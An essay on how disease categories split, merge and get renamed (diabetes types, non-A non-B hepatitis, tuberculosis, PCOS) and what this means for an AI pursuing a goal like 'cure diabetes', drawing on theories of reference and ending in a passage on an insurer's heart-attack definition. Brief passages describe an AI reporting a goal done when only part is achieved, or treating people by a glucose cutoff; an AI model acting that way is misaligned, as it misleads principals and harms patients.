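# Acting on a goal when its target category splits: what the reclassification of diseases shows

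## Disease categories and the ways they change

Doctors sometimes revise disease categories because they find that one name covered several illnesses, that several names covered the same illness, or that some people given a diagnosis never had the problem its name implied. Anyone whose goal was defined by the old category, such as a charity founded to end a disease or an insurer that had promised to pay for its treatment, then has to work out what the goal now means. An AI system that pursues a medical goal faces the same difficulty.

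Suppose an AI is told to "cure diabetes". Its principal is the person or body that gives it this instruction and on whose behalf it acts. "Diabetes" is the target category, the class of cases the instruction tells the AI to act on. The category's extension is the set of actual cases it covers. The AI cannot do much until it has some idea of the extension, and so of which patients the principal means.

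The World Health Organization (2026) put the number of people with diabetes at 830 million in 2022, most of them with type 2, and the number with type 1 at about 9.5 million in 2025. Fewer than one in twenty people with diabetes have a form caused by a mutation in a single gene, according to *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes*, by the American Diabetes Association's practice committee (2025). In 2025 the International Diabetes Federation (IDF) recognised type 5, which follows long undernutrition. Cassella (2026), in *A Distinct New Type of Diabetes Has Officially Been Recognized*, gives an estimate of up to 25 million people with type 5, and the IDF's *Type 5 diabetes* compares it with types 1 and 2. People with diabetes insipidus pass large amounts of dilute urine because of a fault in the hormone vasopressin. The disease has nothing to do with sugar, and in 2022 Arima, Cheetham and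 colleagues, in *Changing the name of diabetes insipidus*, proposed removing the word "diabetes" from its name.

| Condition | What goes wrong | Usual treatment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | The immune system destroys the cells of the pancreas that make insulin | Insulin from diagnosis | IDF |
| Type 2 | The body responds poorly to insulin, and the pancreas makes less of it over the years | Changes in lifestyle, tablets, sometimes insulin later | IDF |
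| Single-gene forms | One mutation disturbs the release or the action of insulin | Nothing, tablets or insulin, depending on the gene | *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* |
| Type 5 | The pancreas develops poorly under long undernutrition and makes too little insulin | Better nutrition, tablets, insulin in low doses | IDF |
| Diabetes insipidus | The body lacks vasopressin or does not respond to it | Desmopressin, for patients who lack the hormone | Arima and colleagues |

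A program that went by the word "diabetes" alone would have included diabetes insipidus before it was renamed in 2022 and might drop it afterwards, though neither the patients nor anybody's wishes had changed. Going by the word is clearly the wrong method in that case. It is much harder to say what the right method is for a person with a mutation in the gene GCK, whose blood glucose is slightly high for life. Complications are rare, and outside pregnancy doctors typically give no treatment. The condition counts as diabetes by the blood test, but it is unclear whether the principal wants it cured.

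### How doctors define a disease

A case definition is the set of written criteria by which a patient counts as having a disease. Doctors have based these criteria on different things, of which symptoms are the oldest. According to Arima and colleagues, Greek physicians used "diabetes", meaning to pass water like a siphon, for anyone who drank and urinated constantly. That definition included patients whether or not their urine was sweet, so diabetes insipidus also counted as "diabetes".

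Pathologists preferred to classify diseases by tissue damage. In 1819 the French physician Théophile Laennec grouped several illnesses together because the bodies of the dead showed the same small granules, the tubercles that give tuberculosis its name. Later in the century bacteriologists began to classify diseases by cause, as doctors do today with the single-gene forms of diabetes.

WHO's *Classification of diabetes mellitus* (2019) gives high blood glucose as the one defining feature common to all types of diabetes, and a fasting level of 7.0 millimoles per litre or more as one way of meeting it. Other tests also count, including HbA1c, which reflects average glucose over two to three months and has a cut-off of 6.5%. The tests identify slightly different groups of people. Under the American rules, a patient with two HbA1c results above the cut-off has diabetes even if their fasting glucose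 is below its own. Who counts as having diabetes therefore depends somewhat on which test the clinic runs, even when the thresholds are fixed.

The last method is exclusion, in which doctors diagnose the disease if nothing else explains the findings. Doctors currently identify type 5 diabetes largely this way. AJMC's *Type 5 Diabetes* (2026) covers a June symposium at which the endocrinologist Nihal Thomas urged doctors to first rule out a series of similar conditions, including a calcifying disease of the pancreas, unusual cystic fibrosis and several genetic disorders. Type 2 is also partly a leftover category. WHO regards its causes as still unclear and expects researchers to identify subtypes that may move to another heading. An AI instructed to "cure type 2 diabetes" therefore has a target that may shrink as the classification changes.

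When a disease is defined by its cause, the definition identifies what a cure should remove, whereas a threshold identifies only a number to lower, which can often be done while the cause persists. Diabetes is defined by a threshold and has several underlying causes, which is a good part of why "cure diabetes" does not point to any one mechanism. Experts now generally agree that every form does involve failing or dying beta cells, the insulin-making cells of the pancreas, and some have proposed rebuilding the whole classification around them. But that proposal includes eleven separate pathways that damage beta cells, so the common factor does not obviously lead to a common remedy.

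### Who keeps the definitions

No single body defines disease categories. WHO maintains the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a coded list that governments and hospitals use for statistics and records. It is now in its eleventh revision. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), whose criteria consist mostly of symptoms. Specialist societies write more detailed rules for their fields and revise them on their own schedules. The American Diabetes Association reviews its standards every year, whereas twenty years passed between WHO's last two classifications of diabetes.

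These bodies also build categories for particular uses. WHO names three uses, which are guiding care, stimulating research into causes, and giving population studies something to count. Its expert group concluded that present knowledge did not allow one scheme to do all three, and put care first. It wanted categories that any clinic could apply at the time of diagnosis, which ruled out schemes that depended on laboratory tests many clinics cannot get or afford. The resulting categories are sensible for choosing a treatment but questionable as a guide for anyone looking for a cure, including an AI that adopted them as its list of research targets.

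The organizations that classify diseases can disagree with each other and reverse their own decisions. WHO listed a malnutrition-related diabetes in 1985 and dropped it in 1999 for lack of evidence that it was a distinct type. In *Classifying a distinct form of diabetes in lean individuals*, Wadivkar, Jebasingh and colleagues (2025) describe the dispute behind that decision as being about whether undernutrition was enough to cause the disease, and argue that newer evidence settles the case for a separate category. The International Diabetes Federation (IDF) agreed and called it type 5. The American Diabetes Association's standards, published in December 2025, still have the conventional four headings (type 1, type 2, other specific types, gestational), with a note that these are under reconsideration. Cassella reports that in October 2026 the IDF was still urging WHO to recognize type 5,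 and that researchers were split over whether doing so was "long overdue" or "unwarranted".

It is reasonable to doubt that type 5 diabetes is a separate disease. BMJ's *Sixty seconds on type 5 diabetes* (2025) quotes the endocrinologist Anoop Misra, who suspects that it may be a range of poorly described type 2 cases. An estimated 25 million people have type 5, but as of June 2026 doctors were still waiting for formal diagnostic criteria. Funders hesitate to pay for research on a condition without a recognised name, but that research is needed to establish precisely who has it.

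### Five ways a category can change

What matters to someone acting on a goal is what a change does to the extension. By that test there are five kinds.

Renaming a disease does not change which cases count as that disease. Polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS), which affects about one in eight women of reproductive age, became polyendocrine metabolic ovarian syndrome (PMOS) on 12 May 2026, according to Endometriosis UK's *PCOS officially renamed to Polyendocrine Metabolic Ovarian Syndrome (PMOS)*. The old name dated from the 1930s and described what surgeons took to be cysts, but ultrasound shows they are follicles that stopped maturing. The Monash Centre for Health Research and Implementation (MCHRI) led the change with a specialist society and a patients' group. According to its summary for clinicians, diagnostic criteria and management stay the same. The work took 14 years and involved 56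 organisations and some 22,000 survey responses. Focus on Reproduction's *PCOS is renamed following unprecedented international consensus* reports that 86% of patients and 71% of health professionals preferred a new name based on the symptoms.

"Cure PCOS" therefore means the same thing after May 2026 as it did before, provided the AI knows that both names refer to the same condition. An AI that read the old name as a description would have looked for cysts to remove. MCHRI estimates that up to 70% of those affected are undiagnosed, and attributes this partly to the old name. If the new name works as its sponsors hope, the number of diagnosed patients will rise without any change in how many people have the condition. The sponsors also want health systems to classify the condition as an endocrine disorder. That wouldn't change the meaning of "cure PMOS", but an instruction about endocrine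 disorders in general would then cover a very large number of additional patients.

A split replaces one category with two or more parts. Diabetes has been split several times. In the eighteenth century the Scottish physician William Cullen added "mellitus" (sweet) to distinguish patients with sugar in their urine, and in 1794 Johann Peter Frank named the other form "insipidus". WHO's first scheme, in 1965, divided diabetes mainly by the patient's age at diagnosis. The 1980 scheme divided it by whether the patient depended on insulin, and later schemes rely more on causes. Under each of these schemes, the parts together covered roughly the same people as "diabetes mellitus" had before, but the split made a single treatment for all of them less likely. A drug that makes the body respond better to insulin addresses an underlying cause of much type 2 diabetes. It does little for a patient with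 type 5, whose body responds to insulin well enough but has too little of it. The remainder consists of the members of the old category who are not helped by a treatment for the other parts. An AI that reports "diabetes cured" when the remainder is large has at best done part of the job.

Mistaking one type of diabetes for another can also kill. Meredith Hawkins, who chairs the IDF's working group on type 5, told the June symposium about a boy she met in a Ugandan village clinic in 2005. Doctors had mistaken his diabetes for type 1 and given him far more insulin than he needed, and he died of low blood sugar. AJMC reports that Hawkins met many such children. These are one clinician's recollections, and they don't establish how common such deaths are.

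Tuberculosis is instead an example of a merge, in which one category replaces several. Nineteenth-century doctors knew consumption, or phthisis, as a wasting disease of the lungs, and scrofula as a disease "of the neck and lymph nodes" (CDC, *History of World TB Day*). *Robert Koch and the Pressures of Scientific Research* (Gradmann, 2001) describes three changes to the category. In 1819 Laennec declared phthisis and several other illnesses to be one disease on the basis of their tubercles. From the middle of the century, German physicians separated them again. Rudolf Virchow had shown them the tubercle's structure under the microscope, and they now saw various ordinary inflammations, some of which later turned cheesy. In 1879 Carl Weigert proposed reuniting the illnesses by cause. Robert Koch presented that cause, a bacillus, to the Physiological Society in Berlin on 24 March 1882, in the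 paper that became *The Aetiology of Tuberculosis*.

Suppose someone had set out in 1880 to cure consumption. By the time *Prof. Koch's Method to Cure Tuberculosis Popularly Treated*, a guide for lay readers, appeared, that person would have learned that consumption "is only one form of tuberculosis", although people still used the two words as synonyms. The goal as worded would not have grown to include scrofula, which is tuberculosis of the neck glands. In practice, including it may take little extra work, because anything that destroys the bacillus in the lungs has a fair chance of working elsewhere, and a researcher who ignored scrofula would be throwing away evidence. A shared cause doesn't guarantee a cure, however. Koch presented his own remedy, tuberculin, in 1890, and it failed badly.

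An exit removes some members from a category altogether. Defining tuberculosis by its bacillus caused exits as well as mergers. An introductory note in *Etiology of Tuberculosis*, an English translation of Koch, mentions lungs with "pseudo-tubercules" that had led doctors to diagnose phthisis. Patients like these had no bacilli, so they had some other disease. They were as ill as before, but the goal "cure tuberculosis" no longer covered them. An exit can also be good news, as with the thyroid tumour now called NIFTP, which pathologists stopped classing as a cancer in 2016. The instruction "cure X" stops applying to both kinds of patient, although the first kind still needs medical care.

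The last kind of change is a threshold change, in which the criteria measure the same thing but the cutoff moves. An example is gestational diabetes, which is raised glucose that doctors first find in pregnancy. A study of more than 23,000 pregnancies found that the risk to mother and child rises steadily with the mother's glucose, and for most complications it found no point at which danger begins. An international group of diabetes and pregnancy specialists therefore had to choose a cutoff. They set it where the odds of a bad outcome reached 1.75 times the odds at the study's average glucose values, and they required only one abnormal reading instead of the two required by the older method. According to *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes*, the group's method was expected to raise the share of pregnancies with the diagnosis from 5–6% to 15–20%, mainly because one abnormal reading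 was enough.

When a clinic adopts the newer method, the number of women covered by the goal "cure gestational diabetes" roughly triples, even though nobody's blood has changed. The added cases are generally milder. Both methods remain in use, so the same instruction can refer to different women at two hospitals in one city. The figure of 1.75 is a judgement about how much risk justifies a diagnosis, and other figures would have been defensible, so an AI cannot find the correct line by studying glucose more closely.

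### Several changes in one episode

Real revisions usually combine more than one kind of change. When Arima and colleagues renamed diabetes insipidus, they gave it two names: arginine vasopressin deficiency (AVP-D), for patients who make too little of the hormone, and arginine vasopressin resistance (AVP-R), for patients whose kidneys do not respond to it. This was both a rename and a split, though doctors had distinguished the two causes since the middle of the twentieth century while still calling both diabetes insipidus.

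Safety concerns finally led the working group to rename diabetes insipidus. Hospital staff who confused it with diabetes mellitus had withheld desmopressin from several patients, resulting in serious harm and some deaths. In a survey of more than a thousand patients with the deficiency form, 85% wanted a new name, and 87% felt that the confusion had affected their care, for instance through unnecessary blood sugar tests. The working group has asked for the ICD to change the name too, and the Society for Endocrinology's *Diabetes Insipidus is formally renamed to AVP-D and AVP-R* lists endorsements from professional societies and from the clinical reference UpToDate.

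WHO's 2019 revision of its diabetes classification abolished the subtypes of type 1 and type 2, merging the categories within each type. It also created a new group of "hybrid" forms for patients who have features of both types.

Type 5 diabetes is the most awkward of these cases because it shows that the kind of change depends on the goal as well as on the medical event. For an AI instructed to "cure diabetes", recognizing type 5 changes the divisions within the target but not its outer boundary, since these patients have high blood glucose under any scheme. For an AI instructed to "cure type 2 diabetes", it removes patients who had been misdiagnosed with type 2 from the target. For someone who has worked on malnutrition-related diabetes since 1985, the category disappeared in 1999 and returned in 2025 under a new name.

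### Why AI systems meet the problem

An AI system usually finishes a task within hours or days, and few diseases are redefined in that time. But the task may serve a much longer mission. A company or institute can keep "cure diabetes" as its goal for a decade and give the same sentence to each new run and each new model. If the mission began in 2016, that sentence could have stayed the same through WHO's 2019 revision, the renaming of diabetes insipidus in 2022 and the introduction of type 5 in 2025.

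Training data is a second source of trouble. Language models learn from text written over many decades, most of which uses the disease categories of its time. Old names persist even in carefully edited documents. The international guideline on PMOS now uses "PMOS/PCOS" in its recommendations but keeps "PCOS" in its technical report, because researchers gathered all the evidence under that name. Both names will remain in use for three years. Sources also disagree about when categories changed. WHO dates its removal of malnutrition-related diabetes to 1999, but BMJ gives 1995 and AJMC gives 1997. A wrong year does little harm, but a model that had learned of the category's removal and not its later return could do more, for instance by telling a clinic in Uganda that no such disease exists.

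An AI may also discover a split itself. To make the case for type 5, Hawkins and her colleagues first spent two to three weeks bringing each patient's glucose down to normal, because very high glucose distorts measurements of how insulin acts. Then they infused insulin at set rates, along with enough glucose to hold the blood level steady. The more glucose a patient needs, the better the body is responding to insulin. These patients responded about as well as lean people without diabetes, and their own insulin production fell between that of type 1 and type 2. The study was small and came from one part of India, so Misra's objection still stands. But an AI searching for a cure would be working with measurements like these, and it could well notice a group of patients who do not fit the existing categories before any committee has met to discuss them.

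At that point the AI's ontology, the set of things and states in its model of the world, includes a disease that the principal has never heard of, while the instruction still uses the old word. Somebody then has to restate the goal in the new terms, a step called goal translation. The AI could also be mistaken. Even Koch, a leading expert on tuberculosis, announced in 1902 that the human and bovine forms were different diseases, a claim that Gradmann calls "ill-fated".

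The outcome measure, the quantity by which the principal judges success (such as survival, symptoms or a blood value), usually dates from before the discovery as well. If the principal who set the goal "cure diabetes" defined success as fasting glucose under 7.0, an AI that worked to that number would try to treat people with the GCK mutation whose glucose is above that threshold, even though their doctors have good reason not to treat them.

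## What the name of a disease refers to after a split

An AI that inherits an old instruction could try to determine the instruction's scope from the meaning of its words. If "consumption" or "diabetes" always referred to a definite set of patients, even one that nobody could yet describe, then the instruction covers those patients, and later reclassification doesn't change that. Philosophers disagree about whether the names of kinds work this way. Most of their examples are metals, liquids and animals, which have clearer boundaries than diseases, so it helps to test the theories on a medical case.

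Hepatitis is inflammation of the liver. By the mid-1970s doctors could test for hepatitis A and hepatitis B, but most patients who developed hepatitis after a blood transfusion had neither. Doctors called the illness "non-A, non-B hepatitis", naming it only by what they had ruled out. In 1989 a team at the Californian company Chiron identified the hepatitis C virus, which turned out to have caused the illness in most of these patients. Others had hepatitis E, a virus that spreads mainly through contaminated water and usually clears without treatment, though it is dangerous in pregnancy. Nobody has ever found a virus in a third group, some of whom had probably reacted to a drug or had an immune disorder that their doctors missed. Two or three months of tablets now cure more than nine in ten people with hepatitis C, but those tablets do not treat the other patients' illnesses.

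Suppose a foundation adopted the goal "cure non-A, non-B hepatitis" in 1985, and an AI is now pursuing it. Once everyone with hepatitis C has taken antiviral tablets, has the AI achieved the goal?

### Whatever fits the speaker's criteria

On the oldest account, a name abbreviates a description. Each speaker associates the word with some property, and the word covers whatever has that property. For a doctor in 1985, the property would have been an inflamed liver with negative tests for hepatitis A and B and no other apparent cause. Patients with hepatitis E met that description, as did the patients whose illness nobody ever explained. The foundation's goal therefore includes all these patients, and the tablets achieve only part of it.

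That verdict depends on reading "no other cause in sight" as of 1985. With today's tests the result is nearly the opposite, because a patient with hepatitis C now has an identifiable cause and no longer meets the description. The category shrinks to people whose illness is still unexplained, and an AI that kept the criteria but updated the tests would drop the patients it could cure. Any category that doctors define by exclusion will shrink this way once somebody finds a cause, so anyone who holds the description account should tie the description to the date of the instruction.

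Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, sets out a more careful version, which Frank Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis developed for the vocabulary of science. Take the assumptions T that define a term F, and put a variable x wherever F occurs in them. The definition is then

F = (ιx) T(x)

which reads "F is the one thing x of which T is true". If exactly one thing fits, F refers to it. If nothing fits, or several things do, F refers to nothing. "Atom", for instance, could name whatever is the smallest part of matter that chemists can separate, differs from element to element and combines in simple whole-number ratios. Experiments have to show whether any such thing exists, so the definition doesn't make atomic theory true by fiat.

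Treated this way, "non-A, non-B hepatitis" might mean the disease due to the one virus, other than A and B, that inflames the liver. At least two viruses fit, C and E, so the term would refer to nothing and the foundation's instruction would have had no target for forty years. If the definition also says that the virus spreads mainly by blood, C is the natural candidate. Nobody in 1985 had settled which of these assumptions belonged to the definition. Papineau accepts that definitions are loose in this way and argues that this is usually harmless, because it usually doesn't affect what the term refers to. Where it does, he recommends tightening the definition. That is sensible advice for doctors choosing new names, but the AI can't learn from it how the foundation would have tightened its own definition in 1985.

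The main objection to descriptions is that speakers can refer to a thing even when nearly everything in their description of it is wrong. In *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave in 1970, Kripke imagines that an optical illusion around the mines has made gold look yellow when it is really blue. If the illusion were discovered, newspapers would report that gold is blue, not that gold doesn't exist. Conversely, iron pyrites has many of the marks by which people first recognised gold, but it isn't gold. Similarly, the lungs with "pseudo-tubercules" that once passed for phthisis resembled cases of the disease but weren't.

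Someone who favours descriptions can reply that the description is a deeper one, so that "gold" covers whatever metal most of the yellow samples consist of. Papineau also points to words that the rival theory explains badly. Physicists introduced "neutrino" and "quark" before they had detected either, so they had no sample to name. "Phlogiston" referred to nothing, but if reference depends only on what lay behind the samples, the word might refer to gas without oxygen.

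### Whatever shares the nature of the samples

The rival theory holds that samples determine what a word refers to, and that descriptions only help people find the samples. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam describes a planet exactly like Earth except that its lakes contain a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. In 1750, an English speaker on Earth and his double on the other planet would have had identical thoughts about "water", and no chemist on either planet could have told the liquids apart. Putnam argues that the word nevertheless referred to H₂O when the man on Earth used it and to XYZ when his double did. Since their minds matched, something outside their minds must explain the difference in reference.

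Putnam's account is roughly that speakers in effect point at samples and presuppose that most of what they have been calling water is the same liquid. Anything else counts as water if it is the same liquid as the samples, and finding out whether it is may take any amount of research. If the presupposition fails, a fallback condition applies. Archimedes might have applied his word for gold to a lump that a modern chemist can easily tell is something else. On Putnam's view he would have been mistaken, because his word never covered that lump.

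The speaker doesn't need to know the test either. Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but held that his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people could tell them apart. A foundation with no doctors on its board can likewise mean something definite by "hepatitis".

The samples for the 1985 instruction were mostly people who had fallen ill after transfusions, and most of them had hepatitis C. On a strict application, the name covered only hepatitis C from the start, and everyone else had been misdiagnosed, just as Archimedes would have been fooled by the lump. The foundation could close once the hepatitis C patients were well. People with hepatitis E or an unexplained illness would have no claim, however sick they were.

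The samples might have been different, though. A doctor in Delhi whose patients had drunk contaminated water could have run the same tests and used the same label for what was mostly hepatitis E. This is very nearly a real version of Putnam's two planets, and the AI would need to know whose patients the foundation had in mind.

Putnam also notes that some diseases, such as tuberculosis, turned out to have a common hidden structure, that others shared only symptoms, and that people were still arguing about multiple sclerosis. If H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, people would have been right to say that there were two kinds of water. Kripke similarly remarks that if tigers proved to be two unrelated groups, there would be two kinds of tiger. So if hepatitis E patients were common among the samples, they belong in the category as a second kind, and if they were rare, they fall outside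 it. Neither philosopher says how common they would have to be.

There is also the well-known qua problem (from the Latin for "as"), which is that pointing at a sample doesn't select one of the many kinds it belongs to. A man who falls ill with hepatitis C after a transfusion is also an example of viral hepatitis, blood-borne infection and liver disease. Hacking (2007), in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same*, thinks Putnam had an answer from the beginning. Two samples are the same liquid if they agree in their important properties, and which properties are important depends on people's interests. Hacking's example is aqua regia, a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acid that alchemists prized because it dissolves gold, which neither acid does alone. They counted a batch as the same stuff if it dissolved gold, whatever its exact proportions.

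This answer saves the theory but makes it much less useful to the AI, which must know the foundation's interests to tell what the word covers. A foundation of virologists might have meant a particular infection, while a charity for people with failing livers probably meant something wider.

Stathis Psillos tried to narrow the candidates by combining descriptions with causes. Rivat (2025) reconstructs his proposal in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*. A term refers to a thing if speakers use the term for whatever causes certain observations, the thing fits the core of their causal explanation, and that core captures the properties of the thing that are indispensable to the explanation. For non-A, non-B hepatitis, the core explanation was roughly that a transmissible agent attacks the liver. That would exclude patients who had really reacted to a drug, but it wouldn't decide between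 hepatitis C and hepatitis E, because each explains some of the cases. Rivat finds a similar weakness in physics, where several candidates at different scales can be equally plausible referents of Galileo's term "heaviness".

### Whether diseases are natural kinds

Gold and water are natural kinds, meaning roughly that their samples belong together whether or not anybody classifies them. If diseases are only convenient groupings, there may be no underlying nature for a disease's name to refer to, and the causal account seems not to apply. An expert group chose the cutoff for gestational diabetes, which is some evidence that diseases are only convenient groupings.

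de Canson, in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, sets out the opposing view. Following the philosopher Harriet Fagerberg, de Canson treats a kind as a cluster of properties that occur together for a reason. In multiple sclerosis, immune cells strip the insulation from nerve fibres. That process explains why patients lose vision, why lesions appear on their scans, why many of them respond to drugs that dampen immune activity, and why they tend to get worse. The patients need not all have the same symptoms. They have the same disease because the same mechanism underlies their illness. The paper's main thesis is conditional, namely that if diseases are natural kinds at all, then they are clusters that a mechanism holds together.

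Hepatitis C passes this test easily. Non-A, non-B hepatitis is more doubtful, because de Canson holds that diagnoses by exclusion, such as fever of unknown origin, do not pick out genuine diseases. The patients share only a symptom. If that is right, the causal account does not work for the old category, although it works for the diseases it was split into. This is a problem when the instruction names the old category. de Canson also warns that a person whose diagnosis fails the test is not necessarily healthy.

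I̶t is possible to resist the comparison with fever.

Non-A, non-B hepatitis was a diagnosis by exclusion, but researchers also suspected that it had a specific cause. In 1985 they were looking for a virus, whereas nobody expects all unexplained fevers to have one source. They were right about most of the patients, who turned out to have hepatitis C. De Canson accepts that a disease can be a natural kind while its mechanism is still unknown.

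Whether two illnesses count as the same disease also depends on how finely one describes their mechanisms. Hepatitis C and hepatitis E both involve an immune attack on liver cells that a virus has infected, but so does hepatitis B, so a broad description would make all three one disease, while a fine one separates them. Someone looking for a cure has good reason to prefer the fine description, since the tablets that cure hepatitis C act on proteins of that virus, but that reason comes from the person's goal.

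Another reply to the objection, from Hacking, is that a theory of names is partly independent of a theory of kinds. A strict believer in essences would deny that aqua regia is a natural kind, because it is only a mixture. Yet its name passed from the alchemists to modern chemists much as the causal account describes. So the names of diseases can work this way even if diseases aren't natural kinds. This reply helps only a little, because where the samples share no hidden structure, Putnam falls back on superficial characteristics, which here are an inflamed liver and two negative tests. The causal account then gives the same answer as the description did.

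### Partly one thing and partly another

Both accounts assume that the old word normally either covered a given patient or didn't. Field dropped that assumption in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). His example is "mass", which is one quantity in Newtonian physics but two in relativity. Proper mass is the same at any speed. Relativistic mass is proper mass divided by √(1 − v²/c²), where v is the body's speed and c the speed of light, so a body with a proper mass of one kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms at 60% of the speed of light. Newtonians believed that mass doesn't vary with speed, which is true of proper mass, and that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true of relativistic mass. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), Field thought their word partially referred to both quantities but did not determinately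 refer to either.

On this approach, a sentence is true if it is true for every possible referent, false if it is false for every one, and otherwise neither true nor false. "Non-A, non-B hepatitis inflames the liver" is true because both hepatitis C and hepatitis E inflame the liver. "The tablets cure non-A, non-B hepatitis" is neither true nor false because the tablets cure hepatitis C but not hepatitis E. For the same reason, the AI's report that it has finished is neither true nor false.

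The idea carries over fairly naturally to instructions, even though they aren't true or false. The AI has definitely complied if it has cured every candidate disease, definitely not complied if it has cured none, and partly complied if it has cured only some. The instruction then partly covers hepatitis E patients. It partly covers the patients with no known virus only if one of the candidates is broad enough to include them, such as "all the hepatitis that the 1985 tests left unexplained". A cautious AI might aim to cure every candidate, but Field's theory doesn't require that, and it could be very expensive.

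Partial reference may be too easy to establish, since almost any old word roughly fits several modern ones. *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton, 2017) suggests a way to tell when this is a problem. If a bag of coins weighs 51 grams and each coin weighs about 5 grams, the bag holds ten coins, because the number of coins must be whole. Similarly, a word can keep its referent despite its users' mistakes when the possible referents are far apart, like whole numbers, but when they are close together, like fractions, a slight change of theory can shift the word to a neighbouring referent.

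Viruses are far apart in this sense, as nothing lies halfway between the hepatitis C and E viruses. If the foundation meant the agent behind most of the transfusion cases, it meant the hepatitis C virus, and there is little need to talk of partial reference. Groups of patients are much closer together. People who fell ill after a transfusion, people with any lasting viral hepatitis and people with two negative tests overlap heavily, and a slight difference in what the foundation meant would change which group its goal concerned.

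### Undecided until somebody decides

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that existing usage sometimes doesn't settle a new case. He called this "open texture" and distinguished it from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people already waver over certain shades. "Mother" is definite in ordinary use, but it becomes unclear how to apply it when one woman supplies the egg, another carries the child and a third brings it up. It is fruitless to ask which of them is the real mother, because the word developed when one woman always did the first two. The underlying premise, according to Margalit's *Open Texture*, is that no set of rules can settle how a word applies in every possible situation, because nobody can foresee them all.

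Jade is a real example, since the word covers two minerals: nephrite, which contains calcium, magnesium and iron, and jadeite, which contains sodium and aluminium. Putnam mentioned it as an interesting case of one name for two structures. In a 2004 book, Joseph LaPorte used it to argue against the view, which Putnam helped to establish, that scientists discover what a word like "water" has referred to all along.

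Chinese craftsmen had long worked nephrite when jadeite began to arrive from Burma. Metapsychology's review of LaPorte's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* explains that, on Putnam's theory, they should have refused to call the new stone jade, but after a period of debate they accepted it. Speakers have also treated similar discoveries in opposite ways. They extended "topaz", which originally meant a yellow stone, to blue stones with basically the same structure, but kept "ruby" for red stones even though stones of other colours had an identical structure. LaPorte sees no error in any of this, because he thinks the earlier usage was indefinite and speakers refined it by a decision that could reasonably have gone the other way.

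On this account, the 1985 instruction neither included nor excluded the hepatitis E patients and the unexplained patients. The AI can't look up a later decision about the old name, because nobody made one. After 1989, doctors moved patients to "hepatitis C" or "hepatitis E" as the tests allowed and let "non-A, non-B" fall out of use. Another review of the book, *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, casts doubt on LaPorte's idea that speakers constantly tend to clear up such indefiniteness, so waiting for usage to settle may not help. Including or excluding these patients is therefore the AI's choice, and it should tell the foundation so instead of presenting the choice as what the words meant.

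*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann did not properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. Perhaps "non-A, non-B hepatitis" had a definite extension in 1985 and people just couldn't know it. The contrast between topaz and ruby is a fair reply. If sameness of structure had fixed both extensions in advance, we would have been misusing one of those words ever since, and hardly anyone seems to think so.

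LaPorte extends the argument to heavy water, whose hydrogen is the heavier isotope deuterium. He claims that chemists refined the vague word "water" to include it, rather than discovering that it is water. *Dwatery ocean* (Massimi 2012) raises a difficulty for that claim. LaPorte could be wrong about water and still right about hepatitis, since a label that records only what an illness is not leaves far more undecided than "water" did.

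### What the words settle

The four accounts differ, but on every reasonable version of them the 1985 instruction covers people with hepatitis C, as long as the description keeps its original date. It doesn't cover people with hepatitis A or B. The AI therefore can't treat the instruction as void because doctors no longer use the name, or drop people with hepatitis C because their illness now has a known cause.

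The accounts disagree about everyone else, and studying the viruses further won't settle that, because the disagreement is about language. Surveys of ordinary speakers don't clearly support any one account. In experiments, people give weight to both appearance and underlying nature, and they judge new samples by how closely they resemble familiar ones. None of the simpler theories fits these results very well.

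When nearly all the samples share one nature, as with tuberculosis after Koch, the causal account gives a usable answer for all but a few patients. It is much less clear what a name refers to when its category splits into several large parts, as jade did. Type 2 diabetes would be such a case if researchers find the subtypes that WHO expects.

Then the AI has to ask why the principal gave the instruction. In 1985, the instruction "cure non-A, non-B hepatitis" could have come either from families who had lost relatives after transfusions or from a health ministry fighting waterborne epidemics. A cure for hepatitis C would have satisfied the families, but most of the ministry's patients would still have needed treatment because they had what is now called hepatitis E.

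## Fixed wording, updated definitions and purpose in insurance and law

The foundation that set out to cure non-A, non-B hepatitis left a one-sentence goal that did not define the disease. Insurers and legislators usually write a definition down because payments depend on it. Their documents can stay in force for decades while doctors redefine the disease, and someone then has to decide whether a particular patient gets paid.

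There are broadly three ways to decide what the text covers. The original-definition reading includes whatever met the definition when the text was written. The current-definition reading includes whatever meets the definition doctors use now. The purpose reading includes the cases the writers meant to deal with, whichever definition fits those cases best. The three readings give the same result for most patients, but not for an Australian man who had a heart attack in January 2014.

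### The CommInsure heart attack policy

CommInsure was the life insurance business of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Its trauma policies paid a lump sum to customers who had a listed serious illness, such as a heart attack. Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood, and CommInsure's definition of a heart attack required, among other things, a troponin level above 2.0 micrograms per litre. One customer's level was 1.9, according to Banking Day's *CommInsure put profits ahead of heart attack payouts*. CommInsure paid him A$10,000 for the stents in his arteries and refused the rest of his A$100,000 cover.

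The history behind that refusal comes mainly from the *Final Report* (2019) of the Royal Commission into Misconduct in the Banking, Superannuation and Financial Services Industry, to which Helen Troup, who ran CommInsure, gave evidence. The company had not changed the substance of its heart attack definition since July 2005, but in October 2012 an international taskforce updated the "universal definition" that cardiologists use. The updated definition requires troponin above the 99th percentile, the level that 99 in 100 healthy people stay below, which varies with the laboratory's test. With some equipment, CommInsure's threshold was 20 times higher. Women were also less likely than men to reach CommInsure's threshold.

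Troup accepted that CommInsure had known about these problems since at least early 2012. Its chief medical officer told colleagues that year that he would personally move to the universal definition. The company considered a change but decided against it. In 2013 it changed only the title, from "Heart attack" to "Heart attack of specified severity".

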